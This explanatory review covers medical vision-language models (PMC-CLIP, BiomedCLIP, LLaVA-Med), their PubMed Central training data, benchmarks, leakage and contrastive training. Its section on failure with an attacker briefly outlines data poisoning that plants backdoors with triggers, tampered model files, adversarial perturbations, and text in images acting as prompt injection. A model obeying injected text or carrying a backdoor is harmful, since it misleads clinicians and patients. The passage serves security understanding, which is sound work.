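# Medical vision-language models (PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP, LLaVA-Med): capabilities, reliability and security

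## What medical vision-language models are and how they are tested

A vision-language model relates images to text. Medical versions learn from X-rays, scans and microscope slides paired with text about them. Researchers use them to find images that fit a description, sort images by diagnosis, answer questions about an image or draft a report on it. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) reviews 15 such models and 17 public datasets for building them. Other researchers still build on PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, all from 2023.

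PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP are contrastive models. Each has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training makes the embeddings of matching images and texts more similar. LLaVA-Med is a generative model that joins an image encoder to a language model, which writes answers.

### One chest X-ray, two models

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a frontal chest X-ray shows pneumonia. In *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested their model on this question with thousands of X-rays. Each X-ray is first shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The image encoder then divides it into 196 small squares and converts them into a single embedding. The text encoder also produces an embedding for each possible description, one for pneumonia and one for no pneumonia, which the paper words as "normal lung".

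What remains is arithmetic. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a number between −1 and 1 that rises as they point in more nearly the same direction. Write I for the image's embedding, P for that of "pneumonia" and N for that of "normal lung". The score for pneumonia is then

$$p = \frac{e^{\cos(I,P)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(I,P)/\tau} + e^{\cos(I,N)/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a small number that the model learns in training. Take invented but plausible values: similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, and a temperature of 0.01. The two similarities are almost equal, yet the formula gives pneumonia 95%. That figure measures which of the offered descriptions fits better. It isn't an estimate of the patient's risk, and the scores always add up to 100%, so a film of a collapsed lung without pneumonia still has to land somewhere between two descriptions that both fit badly.

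This use is zero-shot, meaning the model got no training examples from the task. BiomedCLIP picked the right description for about 79% of the films.

*LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead connects an image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. A projection layer (a single matrix multiplication) converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes in the converted image and the user's question and writes a reply word by word.

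Li and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray from a patient's second day in hospital, after doctors had put in a breathing tube. Asked what the image showed, LLaVA-Med described patchy infiltrates in both lungs, which is close to the published caption. Asked about implanted devices, it said there were several, which might include endotracheal tubes, central venous catheters "and/or pulmonary artery catheters". The caption mentions only the endotracheal tube. Li and colleagues count the exchange as a success, and it is one compared with the reply from LLaVA, the general-purpose model they started from, which described a ribcage with wires coming out of it. But the answer about devices reads more like a list of what intensive-care patients tend to have than a description of this X-ray. A contrastive model can only choose badly from the list it is given, whereas a generative model can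 also hallucinate, meaning it writes something that the image does not support.

### The three models and why they still matter

PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med all learned from figures and captions in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical papers. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained PMC-CLIP on 1.6 million image-caption pairs, about a tenth of the number used for BiomedCLIP.

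| | PMC-CLIP | BiomedCLIP | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Microsoft, University of Washington, Providence Genomics | Microsoft |
| First published | March 2023 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Medical training data | 1.6 million image-caption pairs | 15 million image-caption pairs | 600,000 image-caption pairs, then conversations about 60,000 images |
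| Parts | Image encoder (ResNet-50), text encoder (PubMedBERT), small fusion module | Image encoder (ViT-B/16), text encoder (PubMedBERT) | Image encoder (CLIP), projection layer, 7-billion-parameter language model |
| Output | Match score for an image and a text; after further training, a choice among listed answers | Match score for an image and a text | Written answer |

Li and colleagues' main LLaVA-Med model keeps the image encoder that came with LLaVA, which is from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose contrastive model. It does not use BiomedCLIP's encoder, although Zhang and colleagues describe LLaVA-Med as an extension of BiomedCLIP. Li and colleagues tried BiomedCLIP's encoder in a variant, which scored slightly better. An attack that works on BiomedCLIP's encoder is therefore not evidence about the standard LLaVA-Med unless someone also tests it on that model.

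These models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, but they still matter because they are open. Anyone can download Microsoft's *llava-med-v1.5-mistral-7b*, a later version of LLaVA-Med, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, although Microsoft describes the release as "intended for research use only". Microsoft's model card for BiomedCLIP (*BiomedCLIP-PubMedBERT_256-vit_base_patch16_224*) lists any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope.

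Other projects reuse openly released model files. The documentation for LazySlide, a software toolkit for pathology slides, lists BiomedCLIP among its built-in models. The Hugging Face page for *MedVInT-TE* (2023), a later question-answering model, includes a PMC-CLIP checkpoint among its files, and another Hugging Face page redistributes weights from the PMC-CLIP paper for use in a different project's data pipeline. A weakness in one of these encoders can therefore affect a product whose users have never heard of the encoder. Open models are also useful to security researchers, who can inspect every parameter and run an attack thousands of times without asking permission or involving patients.

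### Tasks and measures

In retrieval, the model is given a caption and must find the matching image among many, or is given an image and must find its caption. The usual measure is recall at K, the share of searches in which the right item is among the top K results. It means little unless the size of the pool is known. Lin and colleagues searched among 2,000 pairs, where a random ranking would put the right item in the top ten 0.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues searched among 725,739, where a random ranking would do so about once in 73,000 searches. Recall at K counts only the original partner as correct, so a different X-ray that fits the caption just as well is a miss.

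Classification means assigning an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Contrastive models can do it zero-shot, as with the pneumonia film, or after further training on labelled examples. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly, and it is misleading when one class is rare. In TCGA-TIL, a set of 2,480 tissue images that Zhang and colleagues used, only 5.9% are positive, so a program that labels every image negative is 94.1% accurate. For that set they instead reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The always-negative program has an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

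LLaVA-Med was designed for visual question answering (VQA). Closed questions have a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no, and researchers score the responses by accuracy. Guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right, so 60% accuracy on them is a poor result.

Open questions are harder to score, and the two kinds of model are scored differently on them. Contrastive models such as BiomedCLIP, once adapted to VQA, choose from a list of answers compiled from the training questions. Li and colleagues point out that this may inflate their scores, because the test answers in these datasets almost always occur in training too. LLaVA-Med answers without a list, and its score is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in its reply. This measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a reply that names three devices where the film shows one can still get full marks. Published tables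 often put the two kinds of score side by side, but small gaps between them mean very little.

### Three question sets

Most of the VQA results for these models come from three datasets.

- **VQA-RAD**, by Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, has 3,515 questions that 15 clinical trainees wrote about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen.
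- **SLAKE**, by Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *SLAKE*, has 14,028 questions in English and Chinese about 642 X-rays, CT and MRI images, some of which call for outside knowledge such as what an organ does.
- **PathVQA**, by He, Zhang and Mou (2020), in *PathVQA*, has 32,799 questions about 4,998 pathology images, which a partly automatic process generated from captions in textbooks and online libraries.

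VQA-RAD is the best known of these benchmarks and in some ways the weakest. Zhang and colleagues note that its test images also appear in its training set, with different questions. Li and colleagues count 313 images in the training set and 203 in the test set. Since the dataset has only 315 images, at least 201 of the 203 test images must also be in the training set. A model fine-tuned on VQA-RAD has therefore already seen almost every test image. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses the dataset but splits it differently to avoid this leak. SLAKE has kept its training and test images separate from the start.

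The VQA-RAD test is also small. It has 272 closed questions, so a score of 80% on them has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because 151 of the 451 test questions are paraphrases of others.

PathVQA is far larger, and *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that about half of its questions are yes/no. Quality is a problem, because a question built from a caption can ask about something the image doesn't show, even though He et al. checked each question by hand. Pathologists compared a filtered version of PathVQA with *PathOPEN* (2026), a much smaller set written by two pathologists, and rated PathOPEN higher both for its answers and for how well the images supported them.

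None of the three test datasets reflects a radiologist's daily work. Lau and colleagues chose single, sharp, unmarked images from teaching cases, and acknowledged that real examinations often contain stacks of images.

### Failure with and without an attacker

Suppose BiomedCLIP labels a chest X-ray showing pneumonia as normal. This is a reliability failure if the model erred because the image was faint or came from a type of scanner that was rare in the training data, and a security failure if someone altered the image to get that label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which excludes ordinary inaccuracy (NIST, 2025).

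Evidence about a model's reliability is poor evidence about its security, and vice versa. Accuracy on a test set is an average over images that nobody picked to cause trouble. An attacker picks an image and searches for a change that makes the model fail, so a model with excellent accuracy may still fail on nearly every image an attacker alters. Conversely, a successful attack in a laboratory doesn't show how often the model errs in ordinary use.

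NIST sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. For a medical vision-language model, four kinds of people could do harm.

The earliest opportunity for an attack is in supplying the training data. An attacker who gets altered images or captions into this data, or into the smaller set a hospital uses to adapt the model, can change what the model learns. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a mark chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. To use the backdoor, NIST notes, the attacker also needs a way to put the trigger on a later input.

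Someone who publishes model files can alter the parameters directly, without tampering with the training data. A hospital that downloads an encoder trusts whoever uploaded that copy, who may not be the original developer.

An image may pass through an archive, export software and an outside company's server on its way from the scanner to the model. Anyone who handles it at these points could add an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to make the model err, or write words into the image. If the model is generative, those words can act as a prompt injection, meaning that the model follows them as an instruction even though its user never intended them as one.

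An attack by the person who types the question requires the least access. The wording of the question alone may steer the answer, and pasted text can also carry a prompt injection. Someone who can ask many questions and keep the answers may also try membership inference (working out whether a given image was in the training data) or use the answers to train a copy of the model. *When Background Matters*, a 2026 attack paper, cites work that copied medical models using only ordinary public photographs.

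Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, and a black-box attack does not. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case. But white-box attacks are also practical against open models, because anyone can download the parameters. Even a hospital that keeps its adapted version of an open model private is exposed to some degree, because an attacker can prepare an altered image using the public original and then use it on the private version. This is called a transfer attack, and its chance of success probably depends on how much the adaptation changed the model.

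## Where the image-text pairs come from

The three models learned from published figures and captions, which differ from hospital records. Authors write captions to support a point in their article, while radiologists write reports to tell other doctors what a scan shows, including what looks normal.

The obvious hospital source was MIMIC-CXR, which Lin and colleagues call the most widely used dataset of medical images with text. It covers 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients from the emergency department of one Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-CXR*, 2019) and has 377,110 chest X-rays from 2011 to 2016 (*Ran Score*, 2026). But it is limited to the chest, and researchers need credentials and must sign a data use agreement (reviewed in *Automated Radiology Report Generation*, 2024). PubMed Central is free and contains almost every kind of medical image. Its figures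 also no longer identify patients, which Lin and colleagues consider a further advantage.

PMC-CLIP was trained on the PMC-OA dataset, and BiomedCLIP on a larger one, PMC-15M. LLaVA-Med's image-caption pairs are a sample of PMC-15M, and GPT-4 wrote its training conversations. LLaVA-Med depends least on published figures because its image encoder and language model had already been trained on general web data.

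### Building PMC-OA

Lin and colleagues started with the open-access papers available on 16 September 2022. Programs did nearly all the sorting, so a planted image-text pair would probably have gone unnoticed.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect papers | 2,478,267 papers |
| Extract figures with their captions | 12,211,907 pairs |
| Keep medical figures | 381,096 figures |
| Cut compound figures into panels and drop non-medical panels | 1,646,592 subfigures |
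| Split captions and match the pieces to panels | 1,003,911 subfigures with a piece of the caption, 642,681 with the whole caption |

The medical filter removed 97% of the figures. It kept a figure only if the caption contained a term from a list of diagnostic procedures and an image classifier ranked "Medical" among its top four of 28 categories. The classifier test lets some charts through. The keyword test is cruder, since it discards a photograph of a rash if the caption names no procedure. *MedPMC* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested keyword matching of this kind against human labels. Its F1 score, which falls when a method keeps the wrong figures or discards the right ones, was 61.7 out of 100. A classifier that used the caption and the article's references to the figure scored 93.2.

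When Lin and colleagues checked about 300 of the remaining figures, around 80% were compound (made up of several panels). To separate the panels, they trained a detector on 2,069 compound figures already separated by hand for an earlier dataset, MedICaT. The detector found 94% of the panels in MedICaT figures held out for testing, but it may have done worse on the rest of the literature. Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-PMC-18M* that a detector trained only on MedICaT had an F1 score of 65 on a different collection of compound figures.

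The captions were harder to split. Lin and colleagues used a tool designed for materials-science papers, and it failed on 37% of the captions. In those figures, every panel kept the whole caption, so an X-ray might be paired with text that mostly describes the microscope slide next to it. For the other figures, a contrastive model matched each panel to the best-fitting piece of caption, with 73% accuracy on MedICaT test figures.

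### What the mismatches cost

If the same error rate holds across PMC-OA, about 271,000 of the 1,003,911 matched subfigures (27%) are paired with the wrong part of the caption. That is about one in six pairs in the whole dataset.

The real number is probably higher, because people had separated the panels and captions in the MedICaT test, whereas PMC-OA used programs that made mistakes. PMC-OA also had only 898,467 caption pieces for the million subfigures, so at least 105,000 subfigures had to share a piece with another. When Kim and colleagues tested PMC-OA's splitting and matching method on a new set of 455 hand-labelled figures, it had an F1 score of 48.5, against 75.2 for GPT-4 Turbo without any special training and 81.4 for their own model. A score of 48.5 is poor, but it doesn't mean that half the pairs were wrong, because the scores compare the wording of the predicted and correct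 captions.

Most of these errors are captions swapped between panels of the same figure. Suppose panel A shows a lung tumour before chemotherapy and panel B shows it afterwards, when it has shrunk. After a swap, the scan of the shrunken tumour has the caption for the large one. Both captions mention a CT scan, a lung and a tumour, so the pair still teaches the model the right general subject, but with the wrong detail. Doctors often want to know such details, for example which side is affected or whether the disease has progressed.

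Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of matching by training PMC-CLIP with and without it, then testing both versions on pairs from ROCO, an older collection of radiology figures. With matching, the right caption was in the top ten for 71.9% of images, up from 70.2%, and the right image was in the top ten for 69.7% of captions, up from 66.4%.

Those small gains are weak evidence that caption noise hardly matters, because the test wasn't designed to detect its effects. ROCO leaves out compound figures, and in a pool of 2,000 pairs the model seldom has to tell apart two scans from the same patient. A better test would have the model choose only among captions from the same figure.

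Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also found little benefit from splitting figures into panels when each panel keeps the full caption of its original figure. They trained one model on 6 million whole figures and another on 18 million panels cut from them. Recall at 200, averaged over three test collections from outside PubMed Central, was 21.2% for the model trained on whole figures and 21.6% for the one trained on panels.

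### PMC-15M keeps nearly everything

Zhang and colleagues made PMC-15M with far less filtering. They downloaded the 4.4 million open-access articles available on 15 June 2022 and skipped those with no figure references or with faulty files. This left 15,282,336 pairs from a little over 3 million articles. They didn't filter for medical content, so the dataset includes statistical charts, tables and diagrams, which are among its most common types of image.

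Half of the images are composite figures, and BiomedCLIP was trained on each of these whole, paired with its full caption. This avoids mismatches between panels and captions but loses detail. When a three-by-three figure is shrunk to BiomedCLIP's input size, each panel is only about 75 pixels wide. A small fracture or lung nodule would be hard to see at that size. Zhang and colleagues also made a version of the dataset split into 46 million panels, but they used it only to estimate how common each type of image was.

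Zhang and colleagues describe PMC-15M, BiomedCLIP's training set, as two orders of magnitude larger than MIMIC-CXR, but it is about 41 times larger. They report that BiomedCLIP trained on no more radiology images than MIMIC-CXR contains, yet it beat BioViL, a specialist model trained on MIMIC-CXR, at recognising pneumonia. They credit the variety of the other images. That may be right, but the two models also differ in ways other than their data.

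### BIOMEDICA and MedPMC

*BIOMEDICA* (Lozano, Sun et al., 2025) collected 24,076,288 pairs from about 6 million PubMed Central articles, with little filtering. Software grouped the images into 2,000 clusters by appearance, and clinicians and scientists labelled each cluster. Plots and charts made up 57% of the images, while clinical imaging and microscopy together made up only 17%. PMC-15M, which was used to train BiomedCLIP, comes from the same archive and was filtered similarly lightly, so much of BiomedCLIP's training data probably consists of plots and charts.

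Lozano and colleagues tested whether this matters by training the same general-purpose model, OpenCLIP, on three sets of pairs: the full 24 million, 8 million with the most common subjects thinned out, and 6 million without charts, tables and equations. They made more passes over the smaller sets, so each model saw about 216 million pairs, counting repeats. Average zero-shot accuracy was 41.4% for the full set, 44.9% for the thinned set and 47.7% for the filtered set. OpenCLIP scored 41.2% before this training, so the full set improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

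It is clearer that filtering helps than how much it helps. The filtered model did better in nine of the ten groups of tasks, but one group consists of a single skin-diagnosis task on which accuracy rose from 23% to 66%. Without that task, the average gain over the full set falls from 6.4 points to 2.3.

MedPMC, which Kim and colleagues released in July 2026, combines filtering with more careful matching. Their software first uses the text around each figure to classify the figure as medical or not. For each compound figure, a model then processes all the panels and the full caption together and generates a separate caption for each panel. If the number of captions doesn't match the number of panels, the software discards the panels. A final classifier removes remaining charts. The dataset contains 11 million pairs from 6.1 million articles, but some of the images overlap, because 3.1 million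 are whole compound figures and 7.3 million are panels cut from such figures.

Five annotators, three of them with medical training, judged 95.3% of a MedPMC sample medically relevant, against 19.7% of a sample from BIOMEDICA, which the abstract calls "a prior PMC-derived dataset". This comparison doesn't cover PMC-OA or PMC-15M. The BIOMEDICA sample contained 432 images, all single-panel figures, and such figures make up only 39% of that dataset. Scans often appear in compound figures, so 19.7% could be too low for the whole dataset, but Lozano and colleagues' own count of 17% suggests it is close. "Medically relevant" is also a broad label. Microscopy from outside pathology makes up 32% of the MedPMC sample, while X-rays, CT and MRI together account for 18%.

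Kim and colleagues then trained a contrastive model on MedPMC and compared it with Lozano and colleagues' BMC-CLIP, changing only the data. The MedPMC model's average zero-shot AUC over 26 test sets was 7.1 percentage points higher (95% CI 6.3 to 8.0), which is good evidence that better data makes a better model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better captions, because it used the version of BMC-CLIP trained on all 24 million pairs, including charts, and not the filtered version, which would have been a stronger baseline.

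Kim and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-Med, a generative model, replacing its usual image encoder with the one they had trained on this data. Its accuracy on the OmniMedVQA question set rose by 16.9 points. On 314 clinical questions from the MMMU benchmark, the gain was 1.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't apply to the original PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, whose training data came from papers available in 2022.

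### What journals print and what they leave out

Image-text pairs taken from papers include only images that someone chose to publish, and better filtering can't add the rest. Kim and colleagues warn that published figures may favour unusual cases, obvious findings, positive results and clear pictures. Papers rarely include a normal chest X-ray except as a comparison for an abnormal one. By contrast, *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports that 82,662 of the 248,263 frontal X-rays (a third) in a MIMIC-CXR training set had the label "no finding", even though they came from emergency patients. A model trained on few normal scans has little chance to learn how much healthy people vary.

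Lin and colleagues point out that 54% of the patients in PMC-OA are male and treat this nearly even split as a sign of fairness. But balance between the sexes doesn't remove any bias in which cases authors choose to publish.

The mix of image types also differs from a hospital's. Only 3.9% of the images in the MedPMC sample were X-rays. Across the dataset's 7.9 million single images and panels, that comes to roughly 300,000 X-rays of all body parts, fewer than the number of chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR.

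Captions also leave out some findings. Zhang and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to find the most similar published X-ray for each of 980 chest X-rays from Providence, a US healthcare organisation, and checked whether the published caption mentioned the same conditions as the hospital report. When the report mentioned atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the caption did too 95% of the time, but for an enlarged heart, BiomedCLIP's matches did worse than those of the general-purpose CLIP. Zhang and colleagues suggest that captions may not cover all conditions as fully as clinical reports do.

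When a caption omits a visible finding, a contrastive model can learn something false. Suppose an author publishes an X-ray to illustrate pneumonia, and the patient also has an enlarged heart that the caption doesn't mention. Training makes the image less similar to the other captions in the same batch. If one of them includes "enlarged heart", the model learns to treat a correct description as a mismatch.

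Other captions include information that nobody could read off the scan, such as the patient's age or a biopsy result. Training a generative model to reproduce these captions teaches it to state details that aren't in the image.

Published images also look different from the originals. They often have arrows and panel letters. The letters are common enough that Zhang and colleagues used text recognition to find them, and Baghbanzadeh and colleagues added similar ones to their artificial training figures. Since an arrow usually points at something abnormal, a model could learn to rely on the arrow, which an original scan doesn't have. Authors also crop images around the finding, and journals compress them. Images in BIOMEDICA have a median size of 709 by 476 pixels and often contain several panels, whereas MIMIC-CXR includes files in DICOM, the format that hospital systems use.

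The biggest omission from published figures is probably the rest of the examination. A CT or MRI study can have hundreds of slices, but a paper prints only the one or two that show the finding. Because the author has already selected those slices, the model isn't trained to search a full scan. Earlier scans, which radiologists rely on to judge whether something has changed, are also mostly missing. MIMIC-CXR allows such comparisons because it has about 3.5 examinations per patient.

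Some compound figures show a patient before and after treatment, but cutting them into panels loses the connection between the images. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) uses this connection by building multi-image training examples from a MedPMC collection of 2.2 million compound figures.

The difference between journal images and clinical ones probably matters more in some specialties than in others. Kim and colleagues compared skin photographs from the Yale New Haven Health System with samples from MedPMC and three public dermatology collections. For 51.5% of the Yale photographs, the most similar image was in MedPMC. A skin photograph in a journal is much like one taken in a clinic, but a single CT slice in a journal is a small, carefully chosen part of what a radiologist sees.

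### Overlap between training figures and test sets

PubMed Central also supplies test images, so a model may have been trained on the images used to test it. Lin and colleagues tested PMC-CLIP's retrieval on ROCO, a collection of about 81,000 captioned radiology images from the same archive as PMC-OA, so they removed ROCO's images from their training data. If anything, this put PMC-CLIP at a disadvantage, because two of the models it was compared with had trained on ROCO's training set.

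The paper doesn't explain how duplicates were identified. A search for identical files would miss an X-ray that a review article had reprinted with a different crop. Even with every duplicate removed, ROCO would still consist of journal figures and captions, the kind of material PMC-CLIP was trained on, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles hospital scans.

Models called "PMC-CLIP" can also differ. The version that Kim and colleagues tested had a different image encoder and was trained on both PMC-OA and ROCO, so its score on ROCO would not be zero-shot. Its score on ROCOv2 may not be zero-shot either, because ROCOv2 is an updated edition of ROCO (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024).

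BiomedCLIP's main retrieval test raises a similar problem. The test pairs come from PMC-15M, where each article contributed about five figures on average. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all of an article's figures on the same side of the train-test split. If they didn't, most test figures came from articles that also had figures in the training data, often from the same patients and with captions worded by the same authors. The test would then be easier than searching through new papers.

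Images can also move the other way, from public test sets into papers. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* uses X-rays from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as illustrations, because the MIMIC-CXR agreement forbids sharing its images. The pneumonia test used for BiomedCLIP also draws on the NIH's public X-rays. This article appeared too late to be in PMC-15M, but earlier ones may well have reprinted X-rays from the same source. This leak is much smaller than the one in VQA-RAD and probably has little effect on the pneumonia test, since a few dozen images seen in training among 9,069 would hardly change the accuracy.

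Kim and colleagues took more precautions than the earlier teams. They chose mostly test sets that came from hospitals, image archives or competitions, and dropped four COVID-19 collections from OmniMedVQA because their images came from the literature. They still couldn't rule out overlap, so they also tested their model on 10,524 of the Yale skin photographs, which were not in its training data. Given a description of a skin condition, the model had a recall at 5 that was 11.7 percentage points higher than BMC-CLIP's, a gain that leaked test images can't explain.

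## PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP: matching images to text

Contrastive training teaches an image encoder and a text encoder to match images with their captions. For each batch of N image-caption pairs, the encoders compute an embedding for every image and every caption. Comparing each image with each caption gives N² similarities. Training aims to raise the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lower the other N² − N. Doctors don't have to label the images, because the figures already have captions in the journals.

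Larger batches make the matching task harder. PMC-CLIP was trained on consumer graphics cards in batches of 128 image-text pairs, while BiomedCLIP used batches of about 4,000 pairs and up to 16 data-centre processors.

### The InfoNCE loss and a worked example

Both models minimise the InfoNCE loss, a number that falls as the matching improves. Zhang and colleagues build it from two probabilities for each pair i:

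$$p_i = \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(c_{ik}/\tau)} \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(c_{ki}/\tau)}$$

Here c is the cosine similarity of an image (first subscript) and a caption (second subscript), and τ is the temperature. The formula for p is the pneumonia score from the earlier chest X-ray example, with N captions in place of two descriptions. It gives the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image i. The formula for q goes the other way, from a caption to the N images. The loss averages the logarithms of both and reverses the sign:

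$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_i + \log q_i\right)$$ If every true match had a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

This example uses one image, three captions and a temperature of 0.1, and covers only the image-to-caption half of the loss. In the first case below, the second patient's caption describes a finding similar to the one in the true caption. In the second case, it describes the same finding, and the model correctly assigns both captions the same similarity to the image.

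| | Similarity, case 1 | Probability, case 1 | Similarity, case 2 | Probability, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Second patient's caption | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Third patient's caption | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| **Loss** | | **0.05** | | **0.69** |

The loss is nearly 14 times higher in the second case, although the model has made no medical mistake. InfoNCE pushes each non-matching caption away in proportion to that caption's probability, so it pushes the duplicate about ten times harder than it pushed the merely similar caption. The model can reduce the loss only by distinguishing the two pairs. Because both pairs show the same finding, it has to rely on an incidental difference, such as the wording of the captions or the cropping of the images.

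### False negatives

Researchers call the duplicate caption a false negative: training treats it as wrong for an image that it describes correctly. (In diagnosis, the same term means a missed disease.)

Medical images in a training batch are much more likely to have similar captions than web photographs, which might show a dog, a bridge and a birthday cake. If one caption in 1,000 describes a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a batch of 4,000 contains about four of them, and training pushes each of the four images away from the other three captions, even though they may also fit it. The problem is worse in hospital data, because a third of the X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR training set mentioned earlier have no finding. A batch of 100 would therefore contain about 33 normal X-rays with almost interchangeable reports.

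Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MedCLIP*, tried to remove these false negatives from chest X-ray training. Their software tags each report sentence with any of 14 finding types that it mentions, and it converts the diagnostic labels of each image into the same 14 types. The cosine similarity of the two sets of tags, s, measures how far the image and the sentence agree medically. A formula then turns these values into a target for each sentence j in the batch:

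$$y_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Training moves the model's probabilities towards these targets, whereas InfoNCE's targets are 1 for the original partner and 0 for everything else. In the second case above, the true caption and its duplicate would both have s = 1 and the unrelated caption s = 0. Their targets would be 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the model would no longer be trained to favour one correct caption over the other. But the formula has no temperature, so a perfect match gets a target at most 2.7 times that of an unrelated caption.

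The method can also match any image with any sentence, including images that came with labels but no report. When choosing among five chest findings, MedCLIP was right 59% of the time, compared with 43% for GLoRIA, an earlier model trained with ordinary contrastive pairs, and the 20% expected from guessing. A version of MedCLIP trained on 20,000 examples also beat GLoRIA, which was trained on about ten times as many.

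This is weaker evidence about false negatives than it seems, because some of the gain may come from MedCLIP's training labels. Those labels include the findings being tested, and GLoRIA did not have them. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the tagging software can miss a negation. A report that rules out pneumonia may then count as a match for an X-ray that shows it.

PMC-CLIP and BiomedCLIP both use plain contrastive training without such a correction. Fourteen chest findings would cover little of PubMed Central anyway, where the figures range from skin photographs to electron microscopy. *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found that earlier remedies dealt mainly with text and two-dimensional images, not full CT or MRI volumes.

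A recent alternative, *BioLoom* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), uses the structure of the articles and needs no medical labels. The BioLoom model's main loss never treats two figures from the same article, or two panels of the same figure, as a mismatch. A second, lightly weighted loss treats panels of the same figure as partial matches. Removing the exemptions from the main loss cut the share of searches that returned the right item first from 57.1% to 52.4% on a test with 15,000 figures. Zero-shot classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 52.9% to 52.2%.

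BiomedCLIP would probably have gained less from this. Yang and colleagues deliberately keep up to three samples from the same figure together when they form batches, which creates many of the false negatives that their method then removes. BioLoom still treats samples from two patients with the same disease as mismatches if they come from different articles. Its second loss gives extra weight to mismatches between images of the same broad type, such as two radiographs, and this improved classification by about two points. Most pairs of radiographs from different articles show different things, so training the model to separate them is usually right.

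### PMC-CLIP

Lin and colleagues built PMC-CLIP from two standard encoders and a fusion module. The image encoder is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which they trained from scratch. The text encoder started as PubMedBERT, a language model already trained on biomedical papers. The fusion module has four transformer layers that process the image's embedding together with the embeddings of the caption's words.

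The fusion module is there for a second training exercise. The software hides 15% of the words in each caption, and the model has to fill them in. Suppose a caption reads "chest X-ray with a large effusion on the left" and the last word is missing. The rest of the text gives no clue to the side, so only the image can supply it. Contrastive matching rarely requires this much detail, because a batch of 128 seldom contains another caption that differs only in the side. The total loss is

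$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked words}}$$

In early 2023, PMC-CLIP achieved the best results yet on most of the tests that Lin and colleagues chose. On the ROCO retrieval test, which used a pool of 2,000 image-caption pairs, it ranked the right caption first for 31.4% of images and the right image first for 28.0% of captions. The best earlier model scored about 23.5% in both directions. Much of the improvement probably came from the amount of training data, because the same design ranked the right caption first for only 12.3% of images when trained on ROCO's own, much smaller collection.

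MedMNIST is a set of 12 image classification tasks, and Lin and colleagues fine-tuned PMC-CLIP on each. The fairest comparison is with a ResNet-50 that had no such pretraining, since the image network is the same:

| Task | ResNet-50 | Best earlier method | PMC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 88.4% | 91.8% | 95.4% |
| Breast images | 86.6% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Skin lesions | 73.1% | 75.9% | 79.8% |

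The pretraining improved results on these three tasks by between five and seven percentage points. These scores were measured after further training on labelled examples, so they do not show PMC-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy.

For visual question answering, the fusion module combines the image and the question into one embedding, and the model picks the listed answer whose embedding is closest. PMC-CLIP answered 77.6% of VQA-RAD questions and 84.3% of SLAKE questions correctly, compared with 77.0% and 83.3% for M3AE, the previous best model. On VQA-RAD the difference is about three questions out of 451, and the test images also appear in the fine-tuning data. On SLAKE it is about 11 questions, if the test has the 1,061 English questions that Zhang and colleagues used.

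Lin and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the loss removed. The figures below are averages over both search directions on ROCO.

| Training | Right item first | Right item in top ten | Skin lesion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 25.5% | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| Plus masked words, from text alone | 29.2% | 68.3% | 78.0% |
| Plus masked words, from text and image | 29.7% | 70.8% | 79.8% |

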